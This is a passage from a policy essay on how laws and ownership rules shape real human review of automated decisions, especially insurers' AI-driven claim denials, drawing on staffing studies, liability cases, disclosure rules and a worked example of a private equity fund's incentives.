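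There is little evidence that the 2024 rules reduced denials. Between 2022 and June 2024, denial rates for post-acute care fell for some types of facility at UnitedHealthcare but rose for all types at Humana. Insurers were still reversing nearly all the skilled nursing denials that patients appealed. Denials might have risen further without the rules, and June 2024 could have been an unusual month.

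### State AI laws and the federal government

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering decisions about jobs, housing, loans and insurance, among others. It would have required deployers to offer an appeal against adverse decisions, with human review if technically feasible. The state postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law requires human review only as far as is commercially reasonable, so a heavily indebted company might argue that it cannot afford to provide one.

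California's privacy rules define human involvement more precisely. From January 2027, businesses that automate important decisions about jobs, housing, credit or health care must, among other duties, tell people about the system. To be exempt, a business needs a reviewer who can interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. These conditions would exclude much nominal review, but they include no minimum review time.

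The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court and criticised Colorado's by name. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a court or Congress could block one, which gives companies a reason to put off hiring reviewers.

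| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR, Article 22 | California SB 1120 | Medicare Advantage rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum time per case | No | No | No | No |
| Reviewer's qualifications | Competence and training | Not in the article | Licensed and competent in the clinical issues | Relevant clinical expertise |
| Authority to overrule | Yes | Yes, in regulators' guidance | Yes, the clinician decides | Yes, the insurer may not rely on the algorithm alone |
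| Number of reviewers | Only for biometric identification | No | No | No |
| Records that could expose nominal review | System logs for six months | None specified | Software open to inspection | Yearly totals of denials and successful appeals |

### What minimum staffing did in hospitals and nursing homes

None of these laws limits how many cases a reviewer handles. Some governments limit how many patients a nurse looks after, and researchers have studied the effects. California has had such limits in hospitals since 2004, and the maximum on ordinary medical and surgical wards is five patients per nurse.

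Linda Aiken and colleagues surveyed more than 22,000 nurses in 2006. Nurses on California's medical and surgical wards had about two fewer patients each than those in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. The researchers estimated that matching California's staffing would reduce deaths after surgery by 14% in New Jersey and 11% in Pennsylvania. But comparing states at one point in time could reflect other differences between their hospitals. Andrew Cook, Martin Gaynor and colleagues instead followed Californian hospitals before and after the state introduced its minimum staffing requirement. Hospitals that had been below the minimum increased their staffing, but patient safety did not measurably improve relative to other hospitals.

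Evidence from Queensland, Australia, is more favourable. In 2016 the state required 27 public hospitals to have on average one nurse for every four patients by day and one for every seven at night. Matthew McHugh and colleagues compared these hospitals with 28 others. The odds that a patient would die within 30 days fell by 11% in the regulated hospitals and did not change significantly in the others. The researchers estimated that fewer readmissions and shorter stays saved about A$69 million, while the extra nurses cost A$33 million.

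Minimum staffing rules may improve care, but employers can also respond in ways that make it worse. Min Chen and David Grabowski studied rules setting minimum nursing hours in nursing homes in California and Ohio. Total hours rose by 5% on average, and inspectors found fewer severe problems. But the rules counted all direct-care staff alike, so homes relied more on aides relative to qualified nurses. They also cut staff whom the rules did not count. An insurer subject to a limit on cases per reviewer could similarly hire less qualified reviewers, or dismiss the employees who obtain missing medical records.

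Inspectors also need reliable data. Grabowski and two colleagues later found that payroll records showed lower staffing than nursing homes had themselves reported, and that staffing rose around the time of inspections. Software that records when a reviewer opens and closes each case would be harder to manipulate than a staffing report, but a reviewer could still leave a case open while doing something else.

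In May 2024 CMS issued a national rule requiring nursing homes to provide at least 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day. At least 0.55 hours had to come from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides, and a registered nurse had to be on site at all times. CMS planned to phase in the requirements over up to five years and estimated that they would cost $43 billion over ten years. Nursing homes objected that they could not find or afford the staff.

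A federal judge in Texas struck down the main requirements of the CMS staffing rule in April 2025. Congress blocked their enforcement until 2034 in July, and CMS repealed them in December, so the staffing minimums never took effect. Exact numbers make a rule easier to enforce, but they also let companies calculate what compliance will cost and decide whether to fight it. A long phase-in gives an owner who plans to sell soon even less reason to prepare.

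### Objections and alternatives

The cost of a minimum review time matters less when more money is at stake in the decision. If a physician costs an insurer $150 an hour, ten minutes of review adds $25 to the cost of each denial. That would have come to $7.5 million for the 300,000 claims that Cigna's doctors denied in two months, many of them for inexpensive procedures. Denying a nursing stay saves about $10,600 on average, so an extra $25 would do little to discourage wrong denials.

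Mandatory review can also delay care. California limits this problem by requiring a clinician's review only when the insurer wants to refuse, delay or change treatment, so software can still approve a request immediately. Wrong approvals may then go unchecked, but insurers lose money on those and so have a reason to look for them, as CVS's tests showed.

A more fundamental objection is that the law may keep people in a process where they add nothing or make the results worse. A law requiring two radiologists to read every mammogram would have prevented the reduction in readings that the MASAI trial found safe. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias can make reviewers overrule correct outputs too often. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter criticises people who see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying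 about the AI.

In a 2022 study of 41 policies on government algorithms, Ben Green argued that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies can make a faulty system seem acceptable. He proposed that before introducing an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using it and show that their planned oversight works. Gaube and colleagues add that poorly designed oversight can leave reviewers responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

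These criticisms are strongest where reviewers have only the information the system has. A human reviewer can still help when the patient or job applicant has relevant information that the system lacks, or when nobody can undo the harm. In other cases, lawmakers could regulate the results and let the company decide how many reviewers it needs.

For example, a regulator could ask independent physicians to re-examine a random sample of 400 denials. If they found 10% were wrong, the true rate would probably lie between 7% and 13%. At one hour per case and $150 an hour, the review would cost $60,000. At the same hourly rate, ten minutes of review for each of UnitedHealthcare's roughly 75,000 post-acute denials in 2022 would have cost about $1.9 million.

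An audit of past decisions would not penalize an insurer for dismissing unnecessary reviewers, but it might reveal that the insurer had dismissed useful ones. Publishing the results would also inform potential buyers of the company, making it harder for a seller to profit from hidden cuts to human review. But the audit would come too late for most of the patients affected, so they would still need a quick way to appeal.

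Regulators can also require companies to publish how often they reverse their decisions. Since 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to publish the percentages of requests that they approve, deny and approve after an appeal. Overall figures can hide a rise in denials for one type of care, as UnitedHealthcare's did for post-acute care.

In its July 2026 letter, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked UnitedHealthcare whether it would support reporting by type of facility. The figures should also distinguish between groups of patients because, according to the letter, naviHealth denied skilled nursing admission to nursing home residents more than three times as often as to other members. Even detailed figures on appeals would miss most possible mistakes, because patients appeal few denials. An insurer could also reduce its reported reversals by making appeals harder or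 rejecting more of them, so regulators would still need to audit denials that nobody had appealed.

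## Rules on owners: control, liability, disclosure and pay

A law requiring human review does not remove an owner's reason for wanting less of it. Lawmakers can also change that reason by limiting what owners may decide, making them pay for harm, helping buyers see what they are buying, or changing how managers are paid. American states have gone furthest with medical practices, where legislators have reacted to purchases by private equity funds and other investors.

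### Limits on who directs doctors

Most American states require doctors, not corporations, to own medical practices. Investors commonly get around this by having a doctor own the practice on paper while a management company runs the business side for a fee. In *Oregon ER doctors win a 'David and Goliath' battle* (Olgin, 2026), the law professor Erin Fuse Brown explains that these doctor-owners often take no part in care and leave hiring and firing to the company. The contract often lets the company choose the next owner if the doctor leaves, according to *Continuing Activity in Application of California's Corporate Practice of Medicine Prohibition* (National Law Review, 2026).

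Under Oregon's SB 951, signed in June 2025, such a company can no longer have the final word on decisions including clinicians' pay and schedules, staffing levels, clinical standards and the time a clinician may spend with a patient (Romney, Maughn and Pakzad, 2025, *Oregon SB 951*). The law does not mention AI, but at a radiology practice where software reads each scan first, these decisions largely determine whether the radiologist's check is real or nominal.

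The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 351* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies only to private equity groups and hedge funds. It bars them from setting how many patients a doctor sees in a given period or approving the choice of medical equipment. The act does not specify whether equipment includes diagnostic software. Investors may still advise on equipment, billing and hiring if a doctor keeps the final approval, so a doctor who approves everything the investor recommends would be reviewing the investor in name only.

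Neither law covers the health insurers whose denials are the best-documented case of weak review, because an insurer is not a medical practice. Both laws also exempt hospitals. SB 351 would not apply to a listed company that managed practices as a fund does, but California's older ban on corporations practising medicine would. Oregon's law covers management companies regardless of who owns them.

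Oregon's law gives management companies and practices that existed before June 2025 until 2029 to comply with its main limits, but those that change owners must comply from 2026. A fund that sells one therefore cannot pass the 2029 deadline on to the buyer. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a company's old software can stay exempt after a sale.

The first test of SB 951 ended before a ruling. PeaceHealth, a hospital system, planned to replace a local group of emergency doctors in Eugene with ApolloMD, a national staffing company, and the group sued. ApolloMD had created a new doctors' practice but had no written contract with it. OPB (2026) reported that the judge called this "a handshake and a wink" and said it did not meet the law's requirements. The next day the parties settled, and PeaceHealth announced it would keep the local group.

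The law's sponsor said the law had worked, but the governor and the speaker of the state House had also pressed PeaceHealth to reverse its plan (Eckert, *With ApolloMD out, PeaceHealth changes its plan*, 2026). ApolloMD says its own clinicians and employees own it (OPB, *PeaceHealth emergency room deal will test new Oregon law*, 2026), so the case provides little evidence of how the law affects private equity funds.

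California has acted against both PE-owned and venture-funded companies. In May 2026 it settled with the PE-owned Aspen Dental for $2 million in penalties and $300,000 for patients. The allegations included breaches of SB 351, according to Ropes & Gray's *California AG Settlement with Aspen Highlights Heightened Scrutiny of CPOD Structures* (2026). In June it settled with Carbon Health, a venture-funded clinic chain. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces First-of-Its-Kind Settlement with Carbon Health* (2026) alleges that contracts let unlicensed managers direct staffing, advertising and insurance negotiations. Carbon Health agreed to pay $4.4 million, and its co-founder $100,000. Because the company was already in bankruptcy proceedings, other executives may notice the co-founder's penalty more than the company's.

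These cases show that states can enforce such limits, but not that patients do better as a result. The closest evidence comes from states that loosened their limits. Gao and colleagues found that hospitals there later had fewer administrators but no fewer clinicians. If tightening the limits has the opposite effect, it might protect the office staff who check software more than it protects doctors.

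The main objection is that medical practices need outside investment, and opponents of Oregon's bill warned that many groups depend on it to survive. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, argues that banning the common succession agreements could deprive practices of capital and management expertise. Doctors who hold shares in the management company may also want the same cuts as the fund, just as audit partners scaled back their own checks before Enron collapsed.

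The American College of Physicians' *ACP says increased oversight of private equity in health care is needed* (2026) proposes safeguards for doctors' control over care and says private equity firms should disclose patients' outcomes. It also proposes that regulators prevent excessive reliance on other clinicians without a physician's involvement. The proposals do not mention AI, but the same concern applies to software that works without a physician's involvement.

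### When the parent company pays

In Shavell's theory, owners take too little care when they can lose only what they have invested. A parent company, such as a fund's holding company, normally does not have to pay its subsidiary's debts. Courts make exceptions when owners abuse the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud.

The Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* made it possible to measure the effect of this protection. The case concerned the Superfund law, which makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Before the decision, federal courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary. In some regions, a parent had to pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or even if it only had the ability to. The Supreme Court ruled that a parent must pay only if it abused the corporate form or ran the polluting facility itself.

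Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where parent companies gained protection with plants in regions that already had the narrow rule. The data cover plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. The comparison allowed for differences between parents and between chemicals, so a decline at one parent or in the use of one chemical should not distort it. In the five years after the decision, toxic releases into the ground rose by 5–9% at plants whose parents had gained protection.

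The plants did not produce more or employ more people, but they made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Such changes resemble human review because they cost money now to prevent harm that may come to light years later. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, and in parents close to financial distress or with existing environmental liabilities. The share prices of the most exposed parents rose about 1% around the court hearing, so investors evidently valued the protection.

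This is stronger evidence than most studies of ownership provide, because a court changed the rule while the owners stayed the same. It is also consistent with Bellon's results for oil and gas producers. But the parents were mostly industrial companies, not funds. And a wrongly denied claim, unlike pollution, may leave no physical trace for a regulator to find decades later.

The *Bestfoods* rule also gives owners a reason to stay out of a subsidiary's operations. A parent is not liable for normal oversight, such as appointing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budget. Under a similar rule for AI, a fund could approve a budget with no money for reviewers and owe nothing, while a fund that sent its own staff to run the review department could be liable for the department's mistakes.

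Parent liability also has drawbacks. Investors may avoid risky but useful businesses, or ask for a higher return. Companies may move risky work to places where the parent would not be liable. A study of 7,400 businesses owned by 67 chemical groups suggests that large companies place their most polluting activities in subsidiaries, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*.

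Massachusetts has a narrower rule. Since April 2025, investors can be liable if they know that a company they own has defrauded the state and do not report it within 60 days. The rule covers private equity funds and anyone who owns more than 10% of a company, in any industry, according to Gibson Dunn's *New Risks for Private Equity* (2025). Suppose the state pays a contractor to have a physician examine every denial, and the contractor bills for examinations that never took place. A fund that owned the contractor and knew about the fraud could owe triple damages if it did not report it in time. The law does not help a patient whose private insurer reviewed a claim carelessly.

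Federal law requires more involvement by the investor before it can be held liable. South Bay, a chain of mental health clinics, was accused of billing Medicaid for care by unlicensed and poorly supervised staff. In a 2021 case, a judge ruled that its private equity owner, H.I.G., could be liable because it had rejected advice to bring the clinics into compliance. H.I.G. then settled for about $20 million. The missing safeguard was human supervision of employees rather than of software.

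The Massachusetts law may discourage buyers from looking closely before a purchase. Gibson Dunn, a law firm that advises investors, recommends thorough checks beforehand but suggests investigating particular government payments in detail only afterwards. Otherwise, the state might later treat the buyer as having known about a fraud. This delay could also help a seller hide a lack of human review.

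Rules can also keep money available for victims by stopping owners from taking it out of the company. In a sale-leaseback, an owner sells a hospital's buildings and the hospital rents them back, which can leave the hospital with fewer assets and a fixed rent to pay. *Private Equity Oversight and Reform* (Fenne, 2026) reports that Massachusetts now bans new sale-leasebacks for acute care hospitals, and that Maine imposed a one-year moratorium on hospital purchases by private equity firms and real estate investment trusts.

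### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has extended liability for defective products to software, including AI. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put the rules into national law. The rules cover products that come onto the market after that date. Some countries will be late. Austria did not yet have a government bill on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

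The directive leaves out most deployers. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* lists the liable companies as manufacturers, importers, distributors and others in the supply chain. An employer that licenses a recruitment program and dismisses the people who checked its output is none of these. A deployer counts as a manufacturer, however, if it develops a product for its own use or substantially modifies someone else's. A taxi company that builds its own driving software would therefore be covered, as would a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand.

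The rules cover death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, a limit that ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses. A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi could claim compensation, but a tenant who paid too much rent because of a pricing algorithm or an applicant wrongly refused a bank loan could not.

Developers now have a reason to care how customers use their products. A developer that may have to pay for injuries could require a hospital to keep a radiologist in the process, or charge it more if it does not. But the developer could also write this requirement into its instructions mainly so that it can blame the hospital later. The directive does not make a fund liable for a company it owns.

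A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to prove fault by deployers as well as developers. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the parties that support the Commission's president disagree about bringing such rules back.

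### What buyers and regulators can see

Disclosure can make it unprofitable to remove useful human review, without anyone deciding how much review a company needs. But most existing rules require disclosure only of who the owner is or that a sale is coming.

Massachusetts requires notice of certain health care deals and, in some cases, yearly financial reports from investors, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Massachusetts H.5159 Seeks to Reshape Private Equity in Healthcare*. California's AB 1415 imposes reporting duties on private equity groups, hedge funds and management companies, as Cooley's *California’s New Laws Targeting Nonclinical Influence on Healthcare* (2025) explains. Medicare has published data on the owners of hospitals and nursing homes since 2022.

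Federal merger review applies only to deals above a size threshold, so a fund can buy dozens of practices one at a time without triggering a review. AJMC's *Private Equity Oversight Gaps Threaten Patient Safety, ACP Warns* (2026) also reports that private equity purchases in health care grew by 167% between 2010 and 2020, while full-time positions at the Federal Trade Commission, which reviews mergers, fell by 17%. Saran, Houghton and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, report that the commission tried to collect more information about each deal, but a legal challenge succeeded and the old rules returned during the appeal.

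An ownership register would help researchers, who often cannot tell which companies to compare, but a buyer could not learn from it whether anybody checks the software. ACEP's *New Analyses Highlight Gaps and Emerging Risks of Health Care Consolidation* (2025) reports that the US Government Accountability Office could not find enough studies on how quality changes when private equity firms, insurers or other corporations take over doctors' practices.

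A more useful report would cover reviewers' workloads, their override rates and their results on planted errors. Evidence from mining suggests that reporting such figures can influence managers. From 2010, American listed companies had to include their mines' safety violations in their financial reports, although a government website already published them. Hans Christensen and colleagues found that violations then fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13%, compared with mines whose owners did not have to report to investors. These improvements came with a slight fall in productivity.

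Companies could manipulate some of these figures. If buyers wanted to see a high rate of overrides, managers could tell reviewers to overrule a few correct decisions each day. The catch rate for planted errors is harder to fake if an outsider chooses the errors, and a company can measure it without revealing how its software works.

Buyers can also protect themselves by contract. A seller might guarantee that each denial gets ten minutes of a physician's time, and agree to repay part of the price if this is false. The lawsuits may be years away, but the new owner can check the guarantee within weeks by counting the reviewers and reading the time logs. Money for the repayment needs to be set aside, for example in escrow for a year, because a fund that sells a company may pay out its profits soon after the sale.

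### Pay and reporting deadlines

Managers can have their own reasons to cut review, so some rules govern their pay. Deferred pay reaches them years after they earn it, and a clawback lets the company take back money already paid. EU law requires large banks to defer at least 40% of bonuses for staff who take significant risks, generally for four years or more. US-listed companies must recover execut

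' bonuses that were based on accounts the company later has to correct.

The American rule would not apply if a company dismissed its reviewers and reported the savings accurately. It also does not cover most companies that PE funds own, because their shares are not listed. Fund managers often accept clawbacks, but these return money to their investors when later deals lose money, not to customers whom a portfolio company has harmed.

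The evidence for longer pay horizons comes mainly from research such as Flammer and Bansal's study of shareholder votes, which did not measure human review. Deferring pay could also make good managers ask for more in total, since they would have to wait for it and might lose it because of a successor's mistakes.

Ending pay that rewards the wrong result may be simpler. Aspen Dental had offered hygienists $50 or $100 for each set of clear aligners they sold, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Settlement with Aspen Dental* (2026). The settlement bars the company from paying staff according to a practice's sales or profit, or basing its own fees on them. Similarly, an insurer could stop paying contractors a share of the spending they avert, and companies could stop paying managers bonuses for reducing headcount.

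A flat fee for each case creates a different problem by rewarding quick reviews. If a contractor receives $25 per case and its physicians cost $150 an hour, a ten-minute review leaves no profit, while a one-minute review leaves $22.50. The contract would also need independent checks of a sample of decisions, with penalties for errors in either direction.

Less frequent reporting might ease the pressure on listed companies to meet quarterly forecasts. In September 2025 President Trump called for companies to report every six months instead of every three. Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said the agency would propose a rule on the change.

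The evidence on whether this would work is mixed. Arthur Kraft and colleagues found that American companies reduced investment when they began to report more often between 1950 and 1970. But Suresh Nallareddy and colleagues found no significant effect on investment when Britain began requiring quarterly updates in 2007 or when it stopped in 2014. Fewer than 10% of the companies stopped issuing the updates within about a year after the requirement ended. Six-monthly reports would also give investors fewer chances to notice that a company had cut its reviewers.

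### How the rules change the $3 million decision

In the earlier worked example, a fund removed human review that cost $3 million a year, then sold the company at 12 times EBITDA to a buyer who did not suspect the problem. Without the review, the company faced $4 million a year in lawsuits, starting four years after the removal. The table shows how much the fund gains from removing the review under different rules, again ignoring discounting.

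| Rule | Fund's gain from removing review |
|---|---|
| No new rule | +$48 million |
| The fund may not decide how much review to keep | +$48 million, but someone else decides |
| The fund must own the company for at least seven years | +$48 million |
| The fund pays for lawsuits over decisions made while it was the owner | +$32 million |
| The fund pays three times the cost of those lawsuits | 0 |
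| The buyer can see that review is missing | −$4 million |

Making the fund pay for the harm it caused does not change its decision here. It owes $16 million, but it has saved $12 million in wages and received $36 million extra from the buyer. Triple damages would cancel the gain only if every victim sued and won. A longer holding period would not change the decision either, because the fund can wait until its last four years of ownership to remove human review.

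Disclosure changes the fund's decision only if it is reliable. The chance of discovery must be at least about 92%, and making the fund also pay for the lawsuits from its own period lowers that only slightly, to about 89%.

Pay rules may be too weak as well. A chief executive who receives 5% of the fund's gain earns $2.4 million by removing review. If a clawback took 5% of the $16 million in later losses, the executive would still keep $1.6 million.

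Owner liability works much better against the other problem in the example, a rare $100 million loss at a company whose owners have only $50 million at stake. If the owners had to pay the whole loss, removing review would cost them an average of $1 million a year instead of saving them that amount. Any liability above the earlier threshold of $75 million would be enough, so it doesn't have to be unlimited.

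Unlike a rule that requires review, disclosure also leaves owners free to remove review that is not worth its cost.
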